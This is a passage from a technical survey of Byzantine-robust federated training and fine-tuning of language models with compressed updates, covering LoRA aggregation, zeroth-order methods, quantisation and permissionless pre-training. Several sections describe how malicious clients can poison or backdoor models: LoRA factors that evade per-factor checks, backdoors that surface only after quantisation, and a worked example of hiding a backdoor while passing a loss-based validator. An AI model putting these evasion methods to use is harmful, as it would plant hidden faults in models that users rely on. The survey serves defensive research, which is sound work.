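Clients in training also differ from the users in these models because they compute each gradient from many examples. At full precision, this weakens attackers. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) proves that when each client has s examples, the unavoidable error is of order γ/√s, plus a sampling term. *Robust Estimation of Discrete Distributions under Local Differential Privacy* (Chhor and Sentenac, 2022) finds that batches also help under privacy, but privacy still multiplies the attackers' effect by √k/ε. For k = 1,024 values and ε = 1, this factor is 32 for any batch size. The result covers privacy noise, not a limit on bits.

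No published lower bound for training, or for optimisation in general, seems to cover both short messages and Byzantine clients. Gupta and colleagues compare their results with a lower bound for robust training without compression, and Liu and colleagues compare their number of rounds with lower bounds for training without attackers.

The upper bound for RoSDHB shows that compression need not raise the final error, at least when clients compute full gradients and can train for as many rounds as they like. This is consistent with the penalty found by Acharya and colleagues, because their users send only one short message. With 1,024 values, that penalty disappears at 10 bits, so users could avoid it by sending 2 bits in each of five rounds, provided the attackers controlled the same users throughout. In training, however, gradients change between rounds, so old messages go out of date. It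 remains an open question how much attackers must gain when clients can send only a fixed total number of bits during training.

### Why majority voting can tolerate more attackers

Majority voting can resist manipulation with one bit per coordinate, rather than 10 bits, because the server needs only the sign of each coordinate and not its size. Voting can tolerate almost half the clients being malicious, but only when honest votes are nearly always right.

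In the paired example, the honest bits favour one answer by only about 51% to 49%. If honest votes were right 51% of the time, the earlier limit on colluders would be about 2%. The adversary of Acharya and colleagues needs only half as many messages because it sees the votes first and changes correct ones. In both results, a small minority can hide a weak signal.

Assumptions about what attackers know matter as much. *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (Nadendla, Han and Varshney, 2013) studies sensors that each send one of M symbols. To leave the server with no information, attackers must control (M − 1)/M of the sensors, which is 50% at 1 bit, 75% at 2 bits and 99.6% at 8 bits. But these attackers don't know which readings the symbols stand for, so each replaces its true symbol with a random wrong one. Attackers who knew the encoding would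 need half of all the sensors, because they could imitate honest sensors that had observed something else, and the server couldn't tell which half was honest.

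## Fine-tuning language models with very small updates

In fine-tuning, clients adapt a pretrained model to a narrower task. The change they need often takes few numbers to describe, so they can restrict training to produce a small update instead of computing a full one and compressing it. Some clients train two thin matrices in place of each large one. Others only measure how the loss changes along a random direction and send a single number or bit.

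### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a pretrained weight matrix W and adds a product BA to it, where B has few columns and A has few rows. Clients train and send only B and A, which are as small as the two thin matrices of the low-rank compressor described earlier. The model uses only the product BA, but the server receives B and A. The simplest method averages each of them separately.

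This doesn't give the average of the products. Suppose two clients adapt a 2 × 2 matrix with rank-one factors. In the table, B is a column, A is a row, and a semicolon separates the rows of the product.

| | B | A | Product BA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | [1, 0; 0, 0] |
| Client 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | [0, 0; 0, 1] |
| Averaging the factors | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | [¼, ¼; ¼, ¼] |
| Averaging the products | | | [½, 0; 0, ½] |

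The true average has rank two, so no rank-one pair of factors can represent it. *FedRot-LoRA* (2026) notes that the average of the products generally has a higher rank than the adapters, so clients cannot simply continue LoRA training from it.

For two clients with equal weight, the true average minus the product of the averaged factors is

¼(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂).

The error is zero if all clients have the same value for either factor. Clients normally start each round from the same factors, so the error depends on how far their factors drift apart during the round. It can therefore grow with the number of local steps and with heterogeneity, as Ma, Fang and colleagues point out in *CFLoRA* (2026).

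### What checks on the factors miss

Many pairs of factors give the same product. If Q is any invertible matrix, BQ and Q⁻¹A multiply to BA. Chen, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Factor Aggregation*, show that a server that averages factors can therefore produce different models from identical client updates. For rank-one factors, Q is just a number, as in these four clients:

| Client | B | A | Product BA |
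|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | [1, 0; 0, 0] |
| Honest | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | [1, 0; 0, 0] |
| Honest, rescaled | (100, 0) | (0.01, 0) | [1, 0; 0, 0] |
| Malicious | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | [−1, 0; 0, 0] |

The first two clients' updates have the same product, but their factors average to zero. The malicious client's B matches the first client's and its A matches the second's, so a server that checks each factor separately finds nothing unusual, even though the malicious product is the exact opposite of the honest one. The same server would flag the third client because its B is 100 times longer than the others, although its product is harmless.

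Factors from honest clients are rarely this scattered in practice, because the clients start from the same point, but a malicious client doesn't have to start there. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) confirmed on LLaMA, ChatGLM and GPT-2 that factors can each pass as normal while their product does harm (*Low Rank Comes with Low Security*).

A robust rule on the factors still gives some protection. Let B̄ and Ā be the honest averages, and B̂ and Â the rule's outputs. Then

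B̂Â − B̄Ā = B̂(Â − Ā) + (B̂ − B̄)Ā,

so small errors in both factors give a small error in the product. But B̄Ā is not the average of the honest updates, so the rule keeps the server close to a target that is already wrong.

The low rank may help against some attacks. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* finds LoRA more robust to backdoors than full fine-tuning. That result concerns training-time attacks in general, though, and a malicious client that chooses its own LoRA factors has more freedom than an attacker who can only poison the data.

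### Closing the gap between factors and products

The simplest remedy, used by FFA-LoRA, is to freeze A at its random starting value and train only B. All clients then share A, so averaging B averages the products exactly. The server's checks also improve, because distances between the clients' B matrices are nearly proportional to distances between their products. This holds because the rows of a random A with thousands of columns are nearly perpendicular and similar in length. However, freezing A restricts what the adapter can learn. RoLoRA instead trains A and B in alternate rounds.

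CFLoRA trains parts of both factors in the same round. The product BA is a sum of r terms, each a column of B times the matching row of A. For each term, the server randomly picks either the column or the row for all clients to train. Averaging error comes only from products of changed columns with changed rows, and no term has both, so averaging is exact. Clients also upload half as many numbers. Ma and colleagues designed the method for honest clients, but it should also make malicious ones easier to check, because a client can no longer choose both the column and the row of a term.

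A server can also keep the products separate by stacking the factors. If it places the B matrices side by side and the A matrices on top of each other, the product of the two stacks is the sum of the clients' products. This makes the download larger. With 20 clients and a rank of 8, the stacked adapter has rank 160, so each client downloads 1.3 million numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix instead of 65,536.

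Checking products takes less computation than applying them. The inner product of two updates, B₁A₁ and B₂A₂, equals the sum of the products of matching entries in the small matrices B₁ᵀB₂ and A₁A₂ᵀ. At rank 8, these matrices are 8 by 8, and computing them takes about half a million multiplications, compared with 134 million to build one full product. Inner products give exact distances, so the server can run Krum on the products without building them. Krum selects one client's pair of factors, so the server does not need to average. In the four-client example, the three honest products are identical, and the malicious one is at a squared distance of 4 from each of them.

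Chen and colleagues propose GLoRA, which also uses quantities that don't depend on how a client factorises its update. The server finds the set of directions that the clients' updates have most in common, then averages the updates within that set. A client can't gain influence over the choice of directions by sending a larger update, but it can gain influence over the final average this way, so GLoRA would need a robust rule at that step to withstand attackers.

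*Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment* (He, Chen and Feng, 2026) addresses unreliable clients with a method called CLAIR. CLAIR subtracts the clients' adapted weight matrices from each other in pairs, which cancels the pretrained weights. If two clients use similar A matrices, the rows of the difference lie in a small shared space. CLAIR splits the differences into a part that fits this space and a part that affects only some pairs, and uses the second part to identify contaminated clients. He, Chen and Feng prove that CLAIR finds the right clients if they differ enough from the rest, and they test it on a small Transformer that learns to copy text. But their definition of contamination depends only on A, so a client that keeps the shared A and reverses its B counts as benign.

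### A hypergraph defence

The most direct test of product checks on language models comes from October 2026. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, present HMP-GAE, which works as follows:

1. The server multiplies each client's factors and subtracts the product of the current global factors.
2. A small neural network condenses the result, and the client's history, into a short vector.
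3. The server groups each client with its nearest neighbours. A client can belong to several groups, which together form a hypergraph, a network whose links can join more than two members.
4. The network passes information within the groups and then tries to reconstruct which clients belong together.
5. A client loses weight if the network reconstructs its links poorly, or if its short vector has changed sharply since the previous round.
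6. The server averages the factors using these weights.

The last step brings back the averaging error because the server evaluates products but still combines factors. The method needs no attack examples or trusted data, but it assumes that malicious clients fit poorly into the pattern of groups. A tight group of colluders might fit that pattern well.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 (about 0.5 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2 (about 1.2 billion) to sort texts by topic. They used five honest clients and two malicious ones, whose models had to stay within a set distance of the global model. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over 50 rounds. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose past updates are persistently similar to one another, and FLTrust compares each update with one computed from trusted data.

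| Defence | AG News, Qwen | AG News, Llama | Yahoo! Answers, Qwen | Yahoo! Answers, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 85.68 | 89.16 | 54.13 | 62.52 |
| FoolsGold | 88.00 | 89.63 | 60.40 | 65.51 |
| FLTrust | 87.47 | 90.23 | 56.54 | 64.64 |
| Same method, pairwise graph | 88.58 | 91.15 | 59.73 | 66.28 |
| HMP-GAE | 88.95 | 91.44 | 61.12 | 66.54 |

HMP-GAE has the highest accuracy in every column, but it leads the best older defence by only about one point. The hypergraph accounts for little of that lead, since a version with ordinary pairwise links comes within 0.4 points in three of the four columns. The weights assigned to clients are stronger evidence for HMP-GAE than its accuracy. On AG News, it reduced both malicious clients' weights to almost zero and kept all five honest clients, while FoolsGold also excluded an honest client for most of the run.

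Li and colleagues may not have tested product checks. In the method section, the server rebuilds the products, but in the description of the experiments, the defence takes the flattened low-rank update as input. If that update consists of the factors, the results provide little evidence about the blind spot. Li and colleagues also don't report accuracy without attackers, so it is unclear how much accuracy the attack removes.

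### Other checks on adapters

*Thermo-FL* (Shrestha, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) combines adapters with sparsification. Phones and other small devices slow down when they overheat, so a hot device trains fewer adapter layers and sends fewer coordinates. Each client therefore sends a different mask, which creates the problems with local masks described earlier. The server filters updates by length, checks their direction while accounting for the masks, and clips large coordinates before averaging. In simulations, this gave the best accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, with and without attackers. These checks apply to changes in the factors, so they have the same blind spot.

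*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) uses a trained classifier to score adapter updates. The scores become less reliable as the model changes, so two of its three versions fix each client's weight after the first few rounds. In those versions, a client that behaves well early and attacks later would keep its full weight. *FedLNS* (2026) screens a compact summary of each update, based on the model's normalisation layers, and so needs no labelled attacks. Adapter training usually leaves those layers frozen, so *FedLNS* suits clients that train the whole model.

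### Sending a seed and a number

A zeroth-order update goes further than an adapter, because the client never computes a gradient. It works as follows:

1. The client uses a seed to generate a random direction z, with one entry per parameter.
2. It measures the loss on a minibatch twice, once with the parameters shifted by μz and once with them shifted by −μz, where μ is small.
3. It divides the difference between the two losses by 2μ to get p, the slope of the loss along z.
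4. It sends the seed and p, and anyone who has the seed can rebuild the update pz.

Suppose the gradient is the toy update (5, −3, 1, 1) and z is (1, 1, −1, 1). The slope along z is 5 − 3 − 1 + 1 = 2, so the rebuilt update is 2z = (2, 2, −2, 2). Over many random directions, the rebuilt updates average to the true gradient, but each one is very noisy. With random signs, the expected squared error is (d − 1)‖g‖², which is 108 here and about 7 billion times ‖g‖² for a model with 7 billion parameters.

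The method can tolerate this much noise in fine-tuning because the loss of a pretrained model curves sharply in relatively few directions, and noise in the flat directions does little harm. Cai, Chen and Zhu (2025), in *FeedSign*, use an earlier result that makes this precise. If r is the effective rank of the curvature, roughly the number of directions in which the loss curves sharply, the noise term in the bound is about r + 2 times as large as with ordinary gradients. Without this structure, the factor would be of order d, and the method would need impractically small steps.

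A zeroth-order client also saves memory, because it needs only enough to run the model. Ordinary training of a large Transformer can take 12 times as much, mostly because of backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients.

### CYBER-0

CYBER-0 applies robust aggregation to the slopes. de Sá Delgado Neto, Bakshi and colleagues (2024), in *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Federated Zero-Order Optimization*, introduced it with the trimmed mean. Egger, Bakshi and Bitar (2025), in *Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, extended it to other robust rules and proved guarantees that allow for heterogeneous data and for losses with many local minima. With one local step, a round goes as follows:

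1. The server and all clients generate the same ν random directions from a shared seed.
2. Each client measures its slope along every direction and sends the ν numbers.
3. The server applies a robust rule to these short vectors.
4. It sends back the ν resulting numbers, and each client rebuilds the update and applies it.

The server could instead rebuild each client's full update and aggregate those, but the result might not be a combination of the random directions, and the server would then have to send every coordinate back. Egger and colleagues give an example with the vectors (2, 2, 0), (0, −1, −1) and (4, 0, −4), which are all combinations of (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The coordinate-wise median of the three, (2, 0, −1), is not such a combination, because its middle entry is not the sum of the other two. Aggregating the short vectors avoids this problem and also confines attackers to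 the shared directions.

The slopes form a random projection of the gradient, so the guarantee relies on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. If the projection distorts distances by at most ε, the robustness coefficient κ grows by a factor of (1 + ε)/(1 − ε). The theorems require

ν ≥ 64 ln(2(h − 1)T/Δ),

where h is the number of honest clients, T the number of rounds with one local step each, and Δ the chance of failure. With nine honest clients, 20,000 rounds and a 1% chance of failure, this is about 1,100 directions. At that minimum ε is 1, so the factor is infinite, and reducing ε to 0.2 takes about 28,000 directions. For general losses, Egger and colleagues note that ν must also grow in proportion to d. They avoid that second requirement by assuming that the loss has bounded slopes.

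Every term in the resulting bound, except the usual one for unfinished training, is proportional to the step size, including those that contain κ and heterogeneity. Long training with small steps would therefore remove the attackers' effect entirely. The theorem probably lacks a term, because the lower bound in the background section shows that some error is unavoidable when honest clients have different data.

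### CYBER-0 on a language model

The experiments used far fewer directions than the theory requires. Egger and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model with about 355 million parameters, using a single direction per step. Three of the 12 clients were Byzantine, the honest clients held moderately different data, and the server used the trimmed mean. In the full-knowledge attack, which was tailored to the trimmed mean, the Byzantine clients see the honest clients' values and try to push the result as far from them as trimming allows. The table shows the highest accuracy during training, in per cent, averaged over three runs.

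| Task | No attack | A Little Is Enough | Fall of Empires | Sign flipping | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 92.9 | 93.3 | 91.7 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| SNLI (logical inference) | 84.3 | 80.8 | 78.4 | 76.1 | 80.0 |
| TREC (question topics) | 94.7 | 93.3 | 91.7 | 87.7 | 92.2 |

The worst attack lowered accuracy by about one point on sentiment and by seven or eight points on the other two tasks. The losses were much larger in the 2024 experiments, where each client held its own set of labels. The full-knowledge attack lowered accuracy from 95.8% to 78.2% on TREC and from 84.6% to 60.1% on SNLI. When the clients' data were alike, it lowered accuracy on these tasks by only 3 to 5 points. Differences between clients' data therefore make attackers harder for CYBER-0 to detect, as they do when clients send full gradients.

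Egger and colleagues tested CYBER-0 on a simpler problem, logistic regression on MNIST, with 64 directions and 10 Byzantine clients out of 40. Under the worst attack, the trimmed mean reached 69.9% accuracy with CYBER-0 and 41.7% with full gradients. When they added nearest-neighbour mixing and adapted the attacks to it, the accuracies were nearly equal, at 58.9% and 58.5%. The first gap may therefore reflect how well those particular attacks suited each method, rather than any protection from the short vectors.

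Each client uploads very little over a whole training run. The 2024 tests on SST-2 used either 20,000 steps with one direction per step or 2,500 steps with eight, and accuracy reached 92.7% in both cases with a quarter of the clients malicious. With either setting, each client uploaded 20,000 numbers in total, or 80 kilobytes at 32 bits each. A single full gradient for the same model would take 1.4 gigabytes.

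### FeedSign

FeedSign reduces each message to one bit. In every step, the server picks a seed, and all clients measure their slope along the same direction z. Each client sends only the sign of its slope. The server announces the majority sign, and everyone moves the model a fixed distance along z in the direction most clients report as downhill.

Cai and colleagues compare this one-bit vote with a method that sends 64 bits, a 32-bit slope and a 32-bit seed. Sharing the seed, which CYBER-0 also does, accounts for half of the difference. A full update for OPT-13B, a 13-billion-parameter language model, takes 24 gigabytes. The votes are also a compact record of training, because anyone with the original model and the seeds can replay them. Cai and colleagues put the record of 10,000 steps at under 200 bytes, but 10,000 one-bit votes take 1,250 bytes.

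The theory of majority voting applies here, except that each client casts a single vote instead of one per coordinate. If five honest clients each report the right sign 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. If one of the five instead reports the opposite of the sign it computes, the majority is right 61% of the time. If that client knows the true sign and always votes against it, the figure falls to 48%, and the model moves the wrong way more than half the time. Training may still progress, because votes are most reliable along steep directions, where a step changes the loss most.

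In the convergence theorem, the loss falls exponentially towards a floor, at a rate proportional to 1 − 2q, where q is the highest chance of a wrong majority. Cai and colleagues argue that differences between clients' data don't raise this floor, but they assume that these differences don't affect each client's chance of a wrong sign, which is hard to justify. In the earlier example with gradients of +1, +1 and −10, two honest clients out of three vote against the true average, and FeedSign would follow their vote.

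### Tests with Byzantine clients

For the language tests, Cai and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, with four honest clients and one Byzantine client. The Byzantine client reversed its sign in FeedSign and sent random slopes in the 64-bit method. FeedSign scored higher on 10 of the 11 tasks:

| Task | 64-bit method | FeedSign |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 79.0 | 83.2 |
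| RTE (logical inference) | 52.1 | 55.9 |
| BoolQ | 59.8 | 59.7 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 35.8 | 42.8 |

The attack barely affected FeedSign on SST-2, where zeroth-order training on a single machine reached 82.6% without attackers. However, the 64-bit method averaged the slopes, so one large random number could spoil a step. A fairer comparison would use a robust rule such as CYBER-0's trimmed mean. The FeedSign attacker also reversed its own sign, the milder of the two attacks in the example above.

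In a second test, 25 clients fine-tuned an image classifier on CIFAR-10. FeedSign withstood one or two attackers, but training suffered with three (12% of the clients). That is far below the 50% that voting can tolerate when honest votes are nearly always right.

All the attacks on CYBER-0 and FeedSign described here aim to reduce accuracy. A client that wants to plant a backdoor could vote according to the backdoor's loss, and the server would have to detect this from only one bit per step.

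### The cost compared with ordinary training

Cai and colleagues tested models ranging from ResNet-18, with 11 million parameters, to OPT-13B. The table gives OPT-13B's scores on some of its 11 tasks when there were no attackers. The first row shows the model before fine-tuning. First-order training means ordinary training with gradients.

| Method | SST-2 | RTE | WIC (word meanings) | COPA (cause and effect) | SQuAD | Average gap to first-order, all 11 tasks |
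|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 58.8 | 59.6 | 55.0 | 80.0 | 46.2 | |
| First-order training | 92.0 | 70.8 | 70.1 | 79.0 | 84.9 | |
| Zeroth-order, one machine | 91.4 | 66.1 | 61.1 | 88.0 | 84.7 | −3.1 |
| 64-bit method | 85.9 | 60.5 | 54.1 | 85.0 | 76.3 | −7.6 |
| FeedSign | 87.3 | 61.0 | 56.0 | 87.8 | 78.0 | −6.4 |

FeedSign scored slightly higher than the 64-bit method, so dropping the size of the slope did no harm. The gap with first-order training comes from zeroth-order training itself, and the overall average understates it because better results on two multiple-choice tasks raise that average. On the seven classification tasks, FeedSign scored 11 points below first-order training on average. On RTE and WIC, it improved on the untrained model by about one point, while first-order training gained 11 and 15 points.

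Part of the gap comes from the number of steps. Cai and colleagues gave every method the same total number of loss measurements along random directions. The single machine used each measurement for a separate step, so with N clients it took N times as many steps as federated training.

Zeroth-order training needs many more steps than first-order training, although neither group measured the ratio on a language model. de Sá Delgado Neto and colleagues could not run first-order robust methods on RoBERTa-large because backpropagation needed more memory than their graphics cards had. For losses with a single well-defined minimum, their theory predicts that zeroth-order training needs about (d + k − 1)/k times as many steps, where d is the number of parameters and k is the number of directions per step. For the MNIST classifier, with 7,840 parameters and 64 directions, that factor is about 123.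 For RoBERTa-large with one direction, it would be 355 million, yet 20,000 steps were enough on 512 training examples. The effective rank of the loss is therefore a better guide to the number of steps than the size of the model.

### Quantising the finished model

Quantising an update is different from quantising a model. Errors from rounding updates can cancel over many clients and rounds, especially if the rounding is unbiased. People who deploy a trained model often round its weights to 8 or 4 bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware, but they do this once, usually with a fixed rule, and after the server has finished its checks.

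Rounding weights can turn a tiny difference between two models into a large one. If the allowed values are 0 and 0.1, a weight of 0.049 becomes 0 and a weight of 0.051 becomes 0.1. Researchers have built language models with backdoors that appear only after quantisation, so a model can pass every safety test at full precision and still be unsafe in the quantised form people use.

Robust aggregation doesn't rule this out. It limits how far attackers can move the full-precision model, but even a small move can push a weight across a rounding boundary. None of the convergence guarantees described so far covers the model after rounding.

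The most direct defence is to test the quantised model itself in each format, with any adapter merged first if people will run it that way. Comparing its answers with those of the full-precision model can reveal a problem, though a backdoor triggered only by rare inputs may go undetected. Defenders can also add a little random noise to the weights before rounding, change the rounding method, or fine-tune again on trusted data. These steps can disrupt a carefully placed backdoor, but they may reduce accuracy, and a step that works for one format may not work for another. When a model's weights are public, anyone can quantise it in a format that its developers never tested.

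## Pre-training language models with compressed updates from untrusted participants

Fine-tuning changes a pretrained model only slightly, so clients may need to send only a small adapter or a few slopes. Pre-training starts from random parameters and changes all of them a great deal, so clients must send much more information. It also takes far more computing power, which some projects now get from strangers on the internet.

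These projects usually train on public text, and each client gets a share of the same collection. Updates from honest clients therefore differ much less than updates from phones or hospitals do. But anyone can join, and the organisers may pay participants, so a client may send a bad update to damage the model or to save on computing costs.

### Many local steps between exchanges

In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a training method in which clients communicate only occasionally. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, describe its rounds as follows:

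1. Every client starts from the same model θ and takes H local steps with AdamW, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter.
2. The client subtracts its final model from θ. The difference, Δ, is its pseudo-gradient.
3. The clients average their pseudo-gradients to get Δ̄.
4. They update a momentum vector, m ← βm + Δ̄, and replace θ with θ − η(Δ̄ + βm), where η is the outer step size.

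With H = 30, clients exchange updates a thirtieth as often as if they shared every gradient. When Sarfi and colleagues removed the momentum in step 4 while testing a 512-million-parameter model, the final loss rose substantially, from 2.760 to 2.868.

However, each DiLoCo message is still as large as the model. For 72 billion parameters at 32 bits, that is 288 gigabytes.

### SparseLoCo

SparseLoCo, which Sarfi and colleagues introduced, compresses the pseudo-gradients and drops the outer momentum. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used it to train a language model with 72 billion parameters. With their settings, a round works as follows:

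1. The client takes 30 local steps and computes Δ.
2. It adds the residual e from earlier rounds, slightly reduced: p = 0.95e + Δ.
3. It divides p into chunks of 4,096 values and selects the 64 largest in magnitude from each chunk.
4. It rounds each selected value to one of four levels, which takes 2 bits, and sends the result.
5. It stores p minus the message as the new residual.
6. All clients average the messages and subtract the average from the model.

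A position within a chunk takes 12 bits, because 4,096 is 2¹². With 2 more bits for each value, a chunk takes 64 × (12 + 2) = 896 bits, compared with 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits uncompressed, a ratio of 146 to 1. Sparsification alone gives a compression ratio α of 64, and the rest comes from using fewer bits per value. If the uncompressed values took 16 bits, the ratio would be 73 to 1. For the 72-billion-parameter model, a message shrinks from 288 gigabytes to about 2 gigabytes.

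The positions take up six times as much space as the values. An ideal encoding would need only about 7.4 bits per position, but Lidin and colleagues found that coming close to this limit added too much overhead.

Error feedback normally repairs some of the damage from compression, but with Top-k and many local steps, it lowered the loss below that of the same method without compression. Sarfi and colleagues suggest that the residual substitutes for DiLoCo's momentum, because it also accumulates past updates. If clients send nearly every coordinate, the residual is almost empty and the benefit disappears.

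The table shows their results for the 512-million-parameter model with eight clients. DeMo is a related method that compresses the gradient at every step.

| Method | Coordinates sent | Steps between exchanges | Message size | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, no compression | 100% | 1 | 1,020 MB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 100% | 15 | 512 MB | 2.76 |
| DeMo | 0.78% | 1 | 10 MB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 15 | 5.5 MB | 2.79 |
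| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 15 | 17 MB | 2.70 |

Covenant-72B's clients sent 64 of every 4,096 values, or 1.56%. In the small-model tests with 16 clients, SparseLoCo at this density had slightly lower loss than DiLoCo when clients took 15 steps between exchanges (2.76 against 2.77), but higher loss when they took 50 (2.92 against 2.87). Covenant-72B used 30 steps, so its settings probably reduced quality a little in exchange for lower bandwidth.

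Choosing coordinates at random did much worse than choosing the largest ones, with a loss of 2.98 instead of 2.70 at 3.12% density. This is a problem for robustness, because a random mask that all clients share is the simplest way to keep their updates comparable.

### Why these messages are hard to compare

Each client picks its own coordinates, so the problem that local masks cause for robust rules, described earlier, is more severe here. If 17 clients each sent an independently chosen 1/64 of the coordinates, about 88% of the coordinates received would have only one sender. Real masks overlap more because honest clients train on similar data, but a coordinate-wise median would need far more overlap to work.

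Distances between messages are not much use either, because when two messages have no coordinates in common, reversing the sign of one doesn't change the distance between them. The server could store a full momentum vector for each client, as RoSDHB does, but for 20 clients and 72 billion parameters those vectors alone would take about 5.8 terabytes.

### Scoring updates by their effect on the loss

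Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, avoid these comparisons with a system called Gauntlet. A validator, which is a computer that can read every submission, tries out an update on the current model and checks whether the model improves. The score is

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − sΔ, D),

where L is the loss, D is a small random batch of training text and s is a step size, usually smaller than the one used in training. A positive score means that the update lowers the loss.

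For small steps, the score is roughly s times the inner product of Δ with the true gradient. For example, if the gradient is (5, −3, 1, 1) and a client sends only the two coordinates largest in magnitude, (5, −3, 0, 0), the inner product is 34, or −34 if the client reverses the update's sign. Computing the score doesn't require knowing which coordinates other clients sent. The validator tests the rebuilt update, so any damage from compression lowers the client's score.

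Grad-BANT, described earlier, also scores updates against data the server holds, but it needs the gradient on that data, whereas Gauntlet only has to run the model.

LossScores vary a lot between rounds, even for a client that does the same thing every time, but rankings within a round are more consistent. Gauntlet therefore ranks the clients it tests in each round and feeds the ranks into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. The rating carries information over from earlier rounds, which matters because the validator can't test every client in every round.

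### Detecting copied work

All submissions are public, so a client could copy another's update and earn rewards without training. To discourage this, the validator assigns each client its own data and computes two LossScores, one on the assigned data and one on random data. It then updates a running average:

μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) · sign(score on assigned data − score on random data).

An update usually improves the model most on the text used to compute it. If a client scores higher on its assigned data than on other data 80% of the time, its μ settles around 0.6. A client that ignores its assignment is equally likely to score higher or lower, so its μ stays near zero. The client's final score is μ times its rating.

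Error feedback may weaken this test, because a message includes unsent values left over from earlier data. Suppose a coordinate of Δ stays the same every round and the client first sends it in round 20. With a decay of 0.95, the client sends about 12.8 times the value for one round, so only 8% of it comes from the current data. If the assignment changes every round, most of what the validator tests comes from earlier assignments. Neither of the two papers on these training runs measures how much this weakens the test.

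### Fast checks and limits on length

The validator also runs low-compute checks on many more clients. It checks that each message arrived in the right time window and has the right format. Each client also sends two parameters from every tensor (array of parameters) in its model, and the validator uses them to estimate how many steps the client has fallen behind, with a limit of three steps.

Each time a client fails a check, the validator multiplies μ by 0.75, so five failures reduce it to 24% of its starting value. This penalises only clients with a positive μ, because the multiplication moves a negative μ closer to zero. The checks mainly catch faults, because an attacker can also follow the format and download the current model.

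A client with a good score could still send an enormous update. In the first large run with Gauntlet, the clients divided each message by its norm before averaging. Covenant-72B instead scaled contributions relative to their median norm. If attackers are a minority, they can't push this median outside the range of honest clients' norms.

### Gauntlet compared with robust aggregation

A robust aggregation rule needs most clients to be honest because it relies only on comparing their updates, whereas Gauntlet scores updates using the training loss. If 12 of 20 clients sent reversed updates, no rule that only compares clients could reliably recover the honest average, but Gauntlet's loss test would tend to give all 12 negative scores.

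However, Gauntlet has no counterpart to the robustness coefficient κ, and no theorem limits how far attackers can move the final model. It also depends on an honest validator. Both runs used Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own tokens. Several validators can score clients there, and each must put tokens at risk. But in the first run, the validator with the most tokens at stake chose which updates everyone should aggregate. The 2025 paper proposes decentralising this choice later.

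The validator needs much less memory than a server that stores a long vector for every client, because it keeps only a few numbers about each one. Most of its computation goes into running the model. To test one client, it calculates the loss on both kinds of data before and after the update, which makes four calculations. With five clients per round, it evaluates 20 small batches and computes no gradients.

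Because the validator tests only a few clients each round, a client that turns malicious can submit several updates before it is tested. If 25 clients take part and the validator tests five at random each round, it submits four on average. The rating and μ then change gradually. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that one bad update could do damage before the client loses its influence, and that Gauntlet may not detect some malicious behaviour at all.

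### Backdoors and the loss test

The loss test could miss a backdoor, for example, because random web text is unlikely to contain the trigger. SparseFed's defence doesn't apply here, because the server doesn't choose the coordinates.

Suppose every update is scaled to length 1, and a client uses 10% of its update's squared length for a backdoor that has no effect on ordinary text. The honest part then has length √0.9, or about 0.95, so the client's LossScore falls by only about 5%. The backdoor part has length √0.1, or about 0.32.

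An attacker could make up for the lower score by training on more data. Passing the loss test this way would take a lot of compute for honest training, but it would also make the attacker look like an especially good participant.

### Templar-1B

The first run with Gauntlet produced Templar-1B, a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, and anyone could join without approval. The run lasted 20,000 rounds and used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. In each round, clients aggregated the updates of the 15 top-scoring participants, and the validator tested the loss for five participants.

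Templar-1B used DeMo to compress updates:

1. The client adds its gradient to a decayed residual.
2. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites each chunk of values as a sum of waves, much as JPEG does with images.
3. It sends the largest wave coefficients and subtracts them from the residual.
4. Each recipient divides every message by its length, averages the messages and reverses the transform.
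5. It takes the sign of every coordinate and moves each parameter by one fixed step.

Sarfi and colleagues later tested which parts of DeMo matter. Selecting the largest values from each tensor as a whole, without the transform, gave a loss of 3.48. Selecting them within chunks reduced it to 2.87, and adding the transform reduced it only a little more, to 2.83.

The final sign operation turns even very small averages into full steps. A single client can therefore decide the direction of a step where the honest messages nearly cancel, much as colluders can in a close majority vote.

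The table compares Templar-1B with a model of the same size that Lidin and colleagues trained conventionally with AdamW. Scores are in per cent.

| | Templar-1B | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 100–200 billion (estimated) | 120 billion |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 51.0 | 51.0 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 71.4 | 71.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 59.2 | 58.9 |

The two models are about equal, but Templar-1B may have been trained on much more text. The organisers could not measure how much data each participant used, and the payments encouraged participants to process more than the standard 400,000 tokens per round. Rewards were proportional to the square of the gap between a client's score and the lowest score, so doubling the gap quadrupled the reward. Lidin and colleagues chose this rule so that people would pool their processors into one strong client instead of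 registering many weak ones, but it would not deter an attacker who doesn't care about the money.

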